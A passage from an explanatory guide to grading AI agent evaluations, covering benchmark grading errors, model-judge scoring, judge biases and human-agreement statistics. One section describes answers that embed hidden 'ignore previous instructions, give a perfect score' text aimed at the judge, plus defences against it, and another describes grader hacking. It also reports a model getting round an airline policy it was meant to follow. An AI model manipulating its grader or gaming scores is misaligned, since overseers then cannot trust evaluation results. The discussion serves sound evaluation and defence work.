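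Grading explains only part of this rise. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published by the benchmark's developers in December 2025, gives separate figures for the two changes. The new scaffold alone raised the score from 42% to 78%. Regrading eight tasks by hand and removing one that nobody could reproduce any more raised it to 95%. So the corrections account for 17 of the 53 points, or about a third. The scaffold's effect also depended on the model. On *CORE-Bench Hard*, the public leaderboard, the older Claude Opus 4.1 scores 51% with the original scaffold and 42% with the new one.

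To avoid overly strict grading, the developers had run each paper's code three times and used the variation to set a range of acceptable answers. But when all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so tiny rounding differences counted as errors. Nobody noticed while the best agents scored around 20%. As agents improved, they began to solve tasks by valid methods that the developers hadn't expected, and the grader marked some of those solutions wrong. The remaining failures on a nearly solved benchmark are therefore a good place to look for grading errors.

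The second case comes from τ²-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers. The airline's policy prohibits changes to basic economy bookings, so the grader counted a refusal as the correct response to such requests. Claude Opus 4.5 got around the rule either by cancelling the booking and making a new one or by upgrading the customer to a higher cabin class and then changing the flight. Anthropic's article describes one such result as failing the evaluation but giving the customer a better solution.

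The outcome was better for the customer, but the airline might object to it. Anthropic acknowledges in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety, that the policy was meant to prevent this outcome. More explicit wording in the policy stopped the behaviour. The problem was therefore partly a badly specified task. If the task's author hasn't decided whether an agent should follow the letter or the purpose of a rule, a grader can't settle the question.

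Anthropic also fixed the loopholes and other errors in the airline tasks. On the corrected version, Opus 4.5 rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 70% to 77.4%. The original grading had made the two models look equal. Anthropic has an interest in corrections that help its own models, but it submitted them to the benchmark's authors and advised against using the airline tasks to compare models.

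Outside researchers found similar problems in the original τ-bench. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. The others had faults such as answer keys that listed the wrong passenger details or required cancellations that the policy prohibited. The CORE-Bench developers add that τ-bench once counted empty responses as successes. This can easily happen when the right action is to refuse, since an agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged.

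### How often test-based graders are wrong

Auditors have studied coding benchmarks most closely, and they have found tests that reject correct solutions as well as tests that accept wrong ones. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, even though experts had already reviewed the benchmark to remove tasks with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch didn't need. One test imported a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the task description, so working patches that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

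OpenAI had chosen tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, so 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the flawed ones would make up 16% of the total.

Some models pass tests like these anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the task description didn't specify. The model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later release of the software. An overly strict test can therefore reward a model for having seen the original solution in training.

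OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated pipeline with human supervision found faults in 27.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found faults in 34.1%. The engineers identified low test coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the pipeline.

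Other audits measured how often wrong patches pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. According to Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, 68 of them (7.8%) failed when the researchers ran all of the projects' own tests instead of the benchmark's selection. The researchers also generated new tests to find patches that behaved differently from the human fix. They checked 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect, four correct and 51 uncertain. From this they estimated that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong. The estimate treats none of the uncertain patches as wrong, so the true rate could be higher.

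In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a higher rate with stronger tests, which rejected 19.78% of patches that had previously passed. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, putting the agent in fifth place. Yu and colleagues call the rejected patches incorrect, but tests that are too strict can also reject correct patches. Wu and colleagues report that 53 of the 500 tasks initially had new tests that depended on details of the human fix. The SWE-ABS team revised or removed these before the main evaluation but may have missed some problems. The 19.78% is best read as a rough upper estimate for the patches the stronger tests could assess.

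METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review patches. The Decoder reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automated tests. Maintainers also care about code quality and project conventions, so some of the patches they rejected may have been correct. METR (2026) assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, so the study can't show how many good patches the tests rejected. OpenAI's audit makes that assumption doubtful.

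Datacurve, which has its own coding benchmark, DeepSWE, measured both kinds of error on the same sample. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 random tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. These percentages are probably shares of all attempts. Datacurve benefits from a poor result for its rival, and an AI model judged which patches were correct, but the high rate of wrongful rejection is consistent with OpenAI's audit.

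Together, these audits suggest that the tests in popular coding benchmarks often misgrade a tenth or more of patches. This error rate is larger than the gap between many leading models, so a lead of two or three points on these benchmarks is weak evidence that one model is better.

Adding tests solves only part of the problem. If a patch must pass every test, a new test may catch wrong patches, but it can't change the result for a correct patch that an existing test rejects. The software that reads the test results can also contain errors. Wu and colleagues describe an audit in which repairs to that software alone changed the verdicts on 79 SWE-bench Verified patches.

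Developers can check for both kinds of error before using a grader. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task and confirming that it passes. A passing solution shows that the task is solvable but does not validate the tests. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which AI-generated tests failed on the original code and passed on the human fix in 59.29% of 619 tasks. Only 9.21% of the tasks had tests that also gave the expected result on every other patch in the sample. Developers should therefore also run the grader on several correct solutions that differ from the reference and on some plausible wrong ones.

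### Why checking results usually works better than checking steps

Checking an agent's steps is usually even more error-prone, because many sequences can lead to the same good result. The agent that used an extra search tool failed Promptfoo's default check even if it reported the weather correctly and booked the right flight. Anthropic found that requiring tool calls in a particular order made tests too rigid, since agents regularly found valid approaches the designers hadn't anticipated. Step checks can also pass a failed attempt, such as when an agent calls the booking tool with the right details but the payment is declined and no flight is booked.

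However, a state check can only catch errors in the parts of the state it inspects. If it checks only for the new reservation, it will miss an agent that also deleted someone else's. The grader can compare the whole database with the expected one, but then harmless differences may cause failures. SWE-bench's second set of tests is a compromise, because it checks that existing functions still work without requiring identical code.

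Some tasks require the agent to take a particular step. A company may want its agent to verify a customer's identity before paying a refund, and the refund's final state won't show whether it did. Anthropic's example refund evaluation therefore combines a state check with a check that the agent called the identity tool and refunded no more than $100. By default, Promptfoo's order check allows other steps between the required ones, so a developer can require the identity check before the refund and let the agent choose its other steps.

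## Model graders: how another model's judgment becomes a score

In Anthropic's example evaluation of a support agent, code can check that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100. A judge model grades whether the agent explained the refund clearly and showed sympathy, which code can't assess. The judge is usually an ordinary language model that produces text, so the framework has to turn that text into a number, and small choices in how it does this can change the score.

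### From prompt to number

*Model Grading*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), details the typical procedure that Inspect's general-purpose model grader follows. Suppose a model answers "It's Paris" when asked for the capital of France.

1. Inspect fills in a prompt template with the question, the answer, a criterion and the grading instructions. Here the criterion is that the answer should name Paris.
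2. The judge writes out its reasoning and ends with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect.
3. Inspect searches the judge's reply for the last grade in that form.
4. Inspect converts C to 1 and I to 0. If the developer has allowed partial credit, the judge can also give a middle grade worth 0.5.

The criterion comes from the test case's target field. If the developer leaves that field empty, the prompt's criterion is blank, and the judge has to work out what a good answer is. If an evaluation applies the same criterion to every test case, the developer can write it into the template instead. UK AISI's example is a sycophancy test in which the judge checks whether a model corrects or reinforces a user's false belief.

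A language model writes from left to right, so its written reasoning can influence the verdict only if it comes first. The output format for Promptfoo's llm-rubric is a JSON object with a reason, a score from 0 to 1 and a pass field, in that order, according to Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric*. The format for OpenAI's score_model grader has a number called "result" and a list of reasoning steps, each with a description and a conclusion. OpenAI says the steps give the judge some space to think, but its documentation lists the result first. If the judge fills in the fields in that order, the steps come too late to affect the result. This matters less for reasoning models, which reason before they start the reply.

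The conversion to a number can also go wrong. The score_model grader replaces any number outside the developer's range with the nearest limit. If the range is 0 to 1 and the judge mistakenly marks out of ten, the grader records a poor mark of 3 as a perfect score of 1.

In llm-rubric, the judge's score and its pass field can contradict each other. Unless the developer sets a threshold, the pass field determines the result, so an output with a score of 0 can pass. If the judge leaves out the pass field, any score above 0 passes, so a rubric that awards partial credit may pass almost everything. Setting a threshold fixes both problems.

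### Replies the framework can't read

Sometimes the judge doesn't follow the requested format. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, tried several reply formats while building a safety leaderboard on HELM. JSON often failed because the judges used quotation marks inconsistently. The most reliable format resembled XML, marking the start and end of each part of the reply. Many newer models can guarantee valid JSON, and Promptfoo's *LLM as a Judge* recommends turning this feature on. This ensures that the framework can read the verdict, but the verdict may still be wrong.

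A framework can also take a score from the wrong part of a judge's reply. Some self-hosted judges return their private reasoning along with the answer, and Promptfoo includes that reasoning by default. *Model-graded metrics*, a page in Promptfoo's documentation, warns that Promptfoo may then read a draft verdict in the reasoning as the final one, or mistake a number there for the judge's choice of winner. Such an error is worse than an unreadable reply because the result looks like any other score. Developers can prevent it with a setting that hides the reasoning.

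When Inspect can't find a grade in the judge's reply, it marks the test case as unscored and leaves it out of the metrics, without asking the judge again. Promptfoo counts an unreadable llm-rubric verdict as a failure, and OpenAI's score_model gave it a 0. Suppose a judge passes 72 of 100 answers, fails 18 and gives unreadable replies for the other 10. The pass rate is 80% if the framework leaves out the unreadable cases and 72% if it counts them as failures. The evaluation service from Together AI, a cloud company, keeps every row in the results file but fails the whole job if more than 30% of rows fail.

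Leaving out unreadable cases avoids penalizing the tested model for the judge's mistakes, but the score is fair only if those cases resemble the rest, and in safety tests they often don't. Kaiyom and colleagues had four candidate judges grade responses from Databricks' DBRX Instruct model to harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. GPT-4o graded all of them, and Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro each graded 99.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 72.8%, mostly because it refused to assess harmful text.

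A judge's refusals can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model gives 60 harmful responses and 40 safe ones, and the judge refuses to grade 27 of the harmful ones. If the safety score counts only the 73 graded responses, it is 55% instead of 40%.

Refusal rates also depend on the test. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a study by Balachandran and colleagues in which judges had to label toxic content. GPT-4o refused 2% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22.5%, Llama 3.1 405B 34.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51.9%. But Llama never refused on the DBRX responses, where its few failures were all formatting errors. These are 2024 models, and current ones may behave differently. A team choosing a judge for harmful material should try each candidate on the worst outputs it expects to see.

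### Labels, scores, comparisons and checklists

The simplest format is a label, as in OpenAI's label_model grader. Labels work well when somebody has to act on the result, for example by blocking a release, and when the developer can describe each category clearly. Promptfoo recommends a plain pass or fail for this purpose.

A numeric score is more useful for tracking gradual progress, but two judges, or one judge on two occasions, may use the scale differently. Few rubrics explain the difference between a 6 and a 7. Promptfoo cites Databricks research that found scales with two or three levels more consistent than scales from 1 to 10. Promptfoo also recommends describing each level, such as 0.5 for a safety answer that someone could misuse but that isn't explicitly harmful.

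OpenAI gives nearly the opposite advice for graders used in training, recommending a smooth score rather than "a pass/fail stamp". Training adjusts the model to raise its score, and the model learns more if a slightly better answer gets a slightly higher score. Someone who only has to decide whether to release a product doesn't need such fine distinctions, so a finer scale would add inconsistency for little benefit.

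In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one. This helps when quality is hard to define but easy to recognise, as in Promptfoo's example of choosing the funniest tweet. Promptfoo's select-best passes the winner and fails every other output, so one of two bad replies will still pass. The results therefore show which system is better, but not whether either is good enough. The number of comparisons also grows quickly as systems are added, and comparing every pair among ten models takes 45 comparisons per test case.

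A checklist splits the judgment into yes-or-no questions. On a safety leaderboard from Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, each harmful prompt has its own list of questions about the response. The harm score is the percentage of questions to which most of the judges answer "Yes". This format suits long answers that must meet several separate requirements, and readers can see which ones an answer missed. But somebody has to write the questions for every prompt, and a simple percentage gives a trivial question as much weight as a serious one.

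Promptfoo describes an option that takes less work, in which an expert writes a short grading note for each test case. In its example, the question is how to delete all the tables in a database schema. Under the note, the answer must explain how to list the tables and drop each one. It may also suggest dropping the whole schema if it warns about data loss, but it must not suggest TRUNCATE, which empties tables without removing them. A note like this lets the judge accept different good answers without relying entirely on its own knowledge of databases.

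### OpenAI's factuality template

OpenAI's Evals repository came with several ready-made judge prompts. A copy of its guide hosted by Spice AI, a software company, lists three of them: fact, closedqa and battle. The factuality prompt is still in use, although the hosted Evals product has ended. Promptfoo still includes it, and Braintrust, which sells evaluation software, has a Factuality grader in a library that adapts many of OpenAI's evals.

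The judge receives the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, then chooses one of five labels to describe how the two answers relate. The examples below come from Promptfoo's *Evaluating factuality*.

| Label | Meaning | Reference | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Consistent, but with less information | Paris is the capital of France and has 2.1 million people | Paris is the capital of France |
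| B | Consistent, with more information | Paris is the capital of France | Paris is the capital of France and home to the Eiffel Tower |
| C | Same details | The Earth orbits the Sun | The Sun is orbited by the Earth |
| D | The answers disagree | Paris is the capital of France | Lyon is the capital of France |
| E | They differ, but not in a way that matters | The Moon is 384,400 km from Earth | The Moon is about 384,000 km away |

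Label E, which lets a judge mark a difference as unimportant, would have helped with CORE-Bench, where code rejected a rounded answer. But a judge can also wrongly accept a rounded answer when the last digits matter.

The judge replies with a single letter or with a JSON object that contains the letter and a reason. Promptfoo's *Factuality* lists default scores of 1 for A, B, C and E and 0 for D, which developers can change. Suppose that, of 100 answers, a judge labels 20 A, 15 B, 40 C, 15 D and 10 E.

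| Rule | Answers that pass |
|---|---|
| Default: only D fails | 85 |
| Incomplete answers (A) also fail | 65 |
| Incomplete answers (A) and additions (B) also fail | 50 |

The model's answers and the judge's labels are the same in every row, but the pass rate ranges from 50% to 85%. Readers can learn little from a published factuality score unless they know which labels counted as a pass.

The default is risky for incomplete answers. If the reference is "Take two tablets a day, but never with alcohol", the answer "Take two tablets a day" fits label A and passes. "I don't know" has no obvious label, but it doesn't contradict the reference, so a judge might label it incomplete and pass it too.

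The judge can't use the reference to check facts that an answer adds. For example, Promptfoo's guide treats an answer as accurate when it says Paris has been the capital of France since 987. That is debatable, because French governments have sat elsewhere for long periods, including at Versailles. The reference, "Paris is the capital of France", gives no date, so whether the judge marks the date as wrong depends on its training data. Promptfoo's search-rubric, which lets the judge search the web, is a better choice when the accuracy of added facts matters.

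Developers can also give partial scores. One of Promptfoo's examples gives 0.8 for label B and 0.7 for label E. With the labels above, the average score would be (20 × 1 + 15 × 0.8 + 40 × 1 + 10 × 0.7) / 100 = 0.79. But the pass rate would remain 85%, because any score above zero passes. A developer who wants additions to fail has to score them 0.

### Judge panels, and how HELM used them

HELM has used machine-learned graders since its first version in 2022, which measured toxicity with a classifier. A classifier is a model trained to detect one property, so it needs no rubric. Promptfoo describes classifiers as cheaper and more consistent than a general judge, but they work only for the categories they support, so a toxicity classifier can't detect whether a polite answer explains how to commit fraud.

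HELM Safety, released in November 2024, instead used two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, as judges. It tested 24 models on five benchmarks. Code graded the multiple-choice benchmark by exact match, and the judges graded the other four. Each response's score was the mean of their two ratings. Kaiyom and colleagues chose these judges because they did well on existing benchmarks and because the other candidates failed to grade some responses.

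The judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, were also among the 24 tested models, so each helped grade its own responses. If a judge rates its own responses 0.1 too high, averaging with a neutral judge cuts the error to 0.05. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a judge, still came first overall. On HarmBench it scored 0.981, compared with 0.829 for GPT-4o. Any favouritism was too weak to put a judge at the top, though it could have affected the order of models with closer scores.

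An average can also hide disagreement between judges. A score of 0.5 might mean that both judges found a response borderline, or that one considered it safe and the other harmful. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests*, which republishes results from a later version of HELM Safety, keeps these intermediate scores instead of rounding them to safe or unsafe, but readers still need the individual ratings to tell the two cases apart.

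Not all of HELM's later leaderboards use panels. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) lists seven benchmarks and describes one, ALRAGE, as model-graded, but it doesn't identify the judge. HELM's long-context leaderboard, from September 2025, uses no judge. It scores summaries of whole novels with ROUGE-L, and every model falls between 0.11 and 0.18. A judge might have separated the models better, though it would have needed a way to check a summary of an entire novel.

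Other frameworks let judges vote. Suppose three judges are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Promptfoo can also require all three judges to pass an answer. Under the same assumptions, this rule would let through 0.1% of bad answers (0.1³) but also reject 27% of good ones (1 − 0.9³). The rule makes sense when a wrong pass is dangerous, but a majority vote is better for most other purposes.

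Real judges don't make mistakes independently, so these figures are optimistic. If all three favour long answers, a vote won't correct the bias. Judges from different companies probably share fewer errors than judges from the same one. Promptfoo's examples use three OpenAI judges so that a single API key is enough, but Promptfoo suggests swapping one of them for another company's model. Three judges also cost about three times as much as one.

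When a judge on a panel fails, Inspect still requires more than half of the full panel to agree. If one of three judges gives an unreadable reply, the other two must give the same grade, or the test case stays unscored. Inspect also offers an older rule that picks the most common grade. Under that rule, the two remaining votes can tie, and the software breaks the tie by the order of the list. The stricter rule leaves more test cases unscored but avoids arbitrary grades.

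### Order, length and confident tone

Promptfoo's guide to judges warns that they may favour an answer because of its position in a comparison, its length or its confident tone, or because it came from the same model as the judge. The guide suggests a remedy for each bias but doesn't report how large the biases are or how well the remedies work. The size of each bias probably varies with the judge and the task, so developers should measure them on their own data.

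To reduce position bias, Promptfoo recommends showing the answers in random order. Together AI's service runs every comparison twice by default, reversing the order the second time, and saves both choices.

Suppose a judge compares systems X and Y on 100 questions. It prefers X on 40 and Y on 30. On the other 30 it can't tell them apart and always picks whichever answer comes first. X wins 70 to 30 if its answers always come first, and loses 60 to 40 if Y's do. Random order gives a result of about 55 to 45 in X's favour, which is fair on average but doesn't show that 30 of the choices were meaningless. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, its choice changes on exactly those 30 questions. The developer can count them as ties, leaving 40 wins for X and 30 for Y. The share of choices that change also measures the bias directly. Running both orders requires twice as many calls to the judge.

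Promptfoo recommends countering a judge's preference for long answers by telling it to penalise unnecessary words. This could also lower the scores of answers that need to be long. A developer can test for both errors by adding a few sentences of harmless filler to some answers and grading them again. If the scores rise, the judge still rewards length. If they fall sharply, the penalty may be too strong. It may be simpler to count the words in code and report length as a separate metric.

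The developer can test for tone the same way, by removing phrases such as "I think" from a wrong answer and checking whether the judge becomes more likely to pass it. Promptfoo recommends writing rubrics about content rather than style. For example, a confident tone is less likely to influence the grade if the rubric says "includes the required cancellation steps" than if it says "is a good answer".

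### Preference for a model's own answers

Promptfoo's remedy for self-preference is to use a different model as the judge, but default settings sometimes cause a model to grade its own answers. Inspect can fall back on the model under test, although a developer can make it stop with an error instead. In Promptfoo, the model under test grades its own answers if a developer sets it in the defaultTest.provider field and doesn't name a judge.

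If neither is set, Promptfoo picks a judge according to the API keys on the user's computer. Someone with an OpenAI key gets an OpenAI judge, while a colleague with only an Anthropic key gets a Claude model. They can then get different scores from the same file and the same outputs. Naming the judge in the configuration file prevents both problems.

A separate judge may still favour models from its own company, since they can share its training data and style. When a company compares its current model with a rival's, a judge from a third company is safer. A panel of judges can also help if no member grades its own company's models, but different panels then grade different models, and one panel may be stricter than another.

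### Different grades on different runs

Judges often run at a temperature of about 1. UK AISI notes that grades for borderline answers can then change from one run to the next. Suppose 40 of 200 support replies are borderline, and the judge is equally likely to pass or fail each of those 40. The number that pass has a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.2 replies, or 1.6 percentage points of the overall pass rate. Two gradings of the same replies could easily differ by two points, so a developer shouldn't treat a gap of that size between two versions of a product as an improvement.

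Developers usually make a judge's grades more repeatable by setting the temperature to 0 and fixing the random seed. UK AISI cautions that a temperature of 0 reduces disagreement between runs but doesn't always remove it. These settings also aren't available for every judge. OpenAI's score_model doesn't support temperature changes for reasoning models, and Inspect ignores the temperature setting while an OpenAI model is reasoning. The OpenAI interface that Inspect uses for GPT-5 and later doesn't accept a seed either. A developer may therefore have to choose between a judge that reasons and one with more repeatable grades.

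Developers can reduce grading noise with any judge by grading each answer several times and averaging the scores. In the example above, averaging five gradings would cut the standard deviation from 1.6 points to about 0.7, but would require five times as much grading. Developers should regrade saved answers, because rerunning the whole evaluation may also change the answers.

### Rubric wording

According to Promptfoo, ambiguous rubrics are the main source of variation in grades, and clear wording helps more than any setting. Promptfoo gives no figures to support this, but examples in the frameworks' own documentation show how easily a rubric can be ambiguous.

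In OpenAI's sample score_model prompt, the judge is instructed to give 1 for an exact match, 0.5 if the answer is "somewhat similar in meaning" to the reference, and 0 otherwise. The sample test uses a reference of 1.0 and an answer of 0.9. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether these numbers are similar in meaning. Since the pass threshold is 0.5, the answer passes if the judge considers them similar and fails otherwise.

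In another example, a German version of the factuality prompt in Promptfoo's documentation shortens label E, which means that the differences don't matter, to the single word "irrelevant". A judge could therefore give an E to an off-topic answer, which would then pass instead of failing because E passes by default.

Developers can make a rubric clearer by listing specific conditions. Promptfoo replaces "Is this a good answer?" with a requirement that the response answer the question directly, include the necessary steps, and not invent refund policies, phone numbers or web addresses. Anthropic suggests writing tasks and rubrics so that two experts working separately would reach the same verdict.

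Anthropic also recommends a separate judge call for each dimension rather than one call for all. Promptfoo gives similar advice and adds that separate calls show which dimension failed. Neither company reports how much this improves accuracy, and judges may still let one dimension influence their score on another. Separate calls also raise the cost, since grading three dimensions with a panel of three judges takes nine calls per answer.

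Grading by even a clear rubric can require facts the judge doesn't have. For example, a support reply might say that a certain monitor has a known power fault. A judge without the product records can only guess if it has to choose between pass and fail. Anthropic recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" to discourage made-up verdicts, but gives no measurements of the effect. The developer still has to decide how to score "Unknown". Counting it as a failure lowers the score for correct claims that the judge can't verify, while leaving it out can raise the score of a model that makes many unverifiable claims. Having a person grade these cases avoids both problems, if there aren't too many of them.

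### Answers that manipulate the judge

A judge reads the answer it grades, so the answer can contain instructions to the judge. In Promptfoo's example, a reply about cancelling a subscription includes a hidden comment that tells the judge to ignore its previous instructions and return a perfect score. Promptfoo's suggested judge prompt labels the answer as untrusted and tells the judge not to follow any instructions in it.

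Inspect has more protections. It reads only the last grade in the judge's reply, so a "GRADE: C" that the judge copies from the answer doesn't count if the judge gives its own grade afterwards. Inspect also puts markers containing a random code around each part of the prompt. It creates the code after the model has written its answer, so the model can't forge a marker to make its text look like part of the grading instructions. An older defence rewrites fake markers in the answer, but UK AISI describes it as only partial because a judge may still recognize the rewritten version.

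Because the random codes make every grading prompt slightly different, Inspect can't reuse stored replies from the judge, and regrading an old log may not reproduce the original grades exactly. Developers who need exact repeats can write a template without the codes, but they lose some protection.

A model can also learn to exploit a judge without hidden instructions if developers train it on the judge's scores. It may start producing more of what the judge mistakenly rewards, which OpenAI calls grader hacking. The judge's scores can't be used to detect this, because they keep rising. OpenAI therefore recommends comparing them with grades from human experts, which will be low if the model is exploiting the judge.

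## Human ratings, and how closely model graders match them

Evaluations use human ratings either as the result or as the standard for grader validation, which measures how well another grader agrees with people. The company with the IT support tickets used them for validation when it compared its judge model's ratings with a technician's on one reply in twenty.

The first HELM evaluation, in 2022, included some human ratings as results. Stanford's researchers wanted to know how well language models could write disinformation, and no established automatic measure existed. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, $15 an hour to read the models' output. In one task, the models wrote headlines to promote a given belief, and the workers rated how strongly each headline supported the belief and how much it looked like real news. In a second task, the models wrote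 social media posts to encourage a divisive action, and the workers judged whether each post addressed the right audience, served its goal and was divisive.

Because of the time and cost, people rated only six of HELM's 30 models. The researchers picked the six with the highest ROUGE-2 scores on news summaries, so they may have missed a model that was persuasive but worded its summaries differently from the references.

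Cost is also the main reason to use human ratings only to check a judge model. But how closely the judge's scores seem to match people's depends a lot on the measure of agreement.

### Three measures of agreement

The Pearson correlation suits numeric scores, such as ratings from 1 to 5:

r = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ is the judge's score for response i, yᵢ is the human rating, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Constant differences don't affect it, so a judge that always gives one point less than the technician still has a correlation of 1 with the technician.

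Cohen's kappa suits labels, such as pass and fail. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In this formula, pₒ is the share of cases on which two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its overall pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

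The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the differences between responses with the differences between raters. It has several versions, and MedHELM uses this one:

ICC(3,k) = (MS_cases − MS_error) / MS_cases

MS_cases reflects how much the average rating varies from one response to another. MS_error reflects how much raters differ on the same response, after adjusting for how generous each rater is overall. ICC(3,k) describes the reliability of the average of k raters, which is higher than that of a single rater. For two raters whose scores are equally spread out, ICC(3,k) equals 2r / (1 + r), so a Pearson correlation of 0.5 becomes an ICC of 0.67. Readers who compare an ICC from one study with a correlation from another can easily mistake this difference between the measures for a difference in how well the raters agree.

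### Why 90% agreement can mean very little

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two graders agree. It misleads when most outputs pass, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time whether or not they notice the same faults. Suppose a technician and a judge model each grade 100 replies and agree on 90 of them. That could happen in any of these ways:

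| Verdicts | Both pass | Both fail | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician passes 90, judge passes all 100 | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Each passes 90 | 85 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 |
| Each passes 50 | 45 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 |

Suppose a technician and a model judge each grade the same 100 replies as pass or fail, and agree on 90 of them. If each passes 50 replies, the judge catches 45 of the 50 that the technician failed. If each passes 90, the judge catches only five of the ten that the technician failed. In this second case, a judge that passed every reply would also reach 90% agreement, but it would be useless because it would catch no failures.

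The same gap between percent agreement and kappa appears in real studies. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026), a review of 134 studies, describes one in which a judge agreed with experts 80% of the time but had a kappa of 0.59. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), three models classified the wording of grading criteria. They agreed with each other 80% of the time, but chance would have produced 65% agreement, so kappa, in a version for more than two raters, was (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.43.

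Kappa depends on how common failures are, so kappas from two datasets with different pass rates aren't directly comparable. A team that mainly wants to catch bad outputs should also report the share of outputs rejected by human raters that the judge also rejected.

A model grader's kappa with human annotators is easier to interpret next to the annotators' kappa with one another. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, reports both. Its judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of labels (κ = 0.71), and the annotators agreed with one another on 88.9% (κ = 0.76). Many researchers treat the human figure as a ceiling, reasoning that a grader can't agree with people more than people agree with one another. The medical studies below show that this comparison needs care.

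### HELM Instruct: weak on single responses, strong on averages

In *HELM Instruct* (February 2024), Zhang, Mai and colleagues had people and models grade the same responses. Four models responded to seven scenarios, which were sets of everyday requests, such as how to get rid of the smell in gym shoes. The four evaluators were Mechanical Turk workers, workers hired through Scale AI, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Each evaluator rated every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness.

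The researchers screened 19 experienced Mechanical Turk workers and kept the 16 whose ratings came within one point of the researchers' own labels on more than 85% of 17 test examples. This test was lenient, since a worker who always answered 4 would be within a point of any label from 3 to 5. Paying two workers to rate each response cost $0.76 in total. Each scenario had at most 100 instructions, so there were at most 2,800 responses to rate. Rating that many would cost about $2,100 before fees, which is affordable once but not every time a developer changes a prompt.

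GPT-4's ratings of single responses correlated at 0.66 with the Mechanical Turk workers' ratings and 0.56 with the Scale workers'. Claude v1.3 did worse, at 0.50 and 0.48. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the ratings within each scenario, GPT-4's correlations rose to 0.85 with the Mechanical Turk workers and 0.90 with the Scale workers.

Averaging helps because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose each rating is the response's true quality plus a random error, and both quality and error have a variance of 1. The correlation between two graders' ratings of single responses is then 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If each grader's ratings are averaged over groups of 100 responses, the error variance falls to 0.01. If the groups' true averages have a variance of 0.1, the correlation between the graders' averages is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.91.

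The improvement depends on real differences between the groups. If the groups differ only because each happens to contain different responses, their true averages also have a variance of 0.01, and the correlation stays at 0.5. A judge that reliably separates a strong model from a weak one may therefore be no help in comparing two models of nearly equal quality, which is often the comparison a developer cares about.

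Averaging also can't remove errors that always go the same way. If a judge adds 0.3 points to every long answer, a model that writes only long answers will average 0.3 points too high, however many responses are scored. The high correlations may also come partly from differences in difficulty between scenarios. If people and GPT-4 both give every model lower marks on a hard scenario, the correlation between their averages goes up, but this doesn't show that they would rank the models in the same order.

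Agreement also varied by criterion, and was highest on harmlessness and completeness and lowest on understandability and conciseness. The model graders gave most responses 5 out of 5 for understandability, which left almost no variation to compare with the human ratings. They graded conciseness more strictly than people did. The human workers had detailed guidelines and graded examples, which the researchers withheld from the models to save money, so better instructions might have improved agreement.

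GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 are long out of date, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current judges. The effect of averaging is arithmetic, so it applies to any grader.

### MedHELM: a judge panel and 20 clinicians

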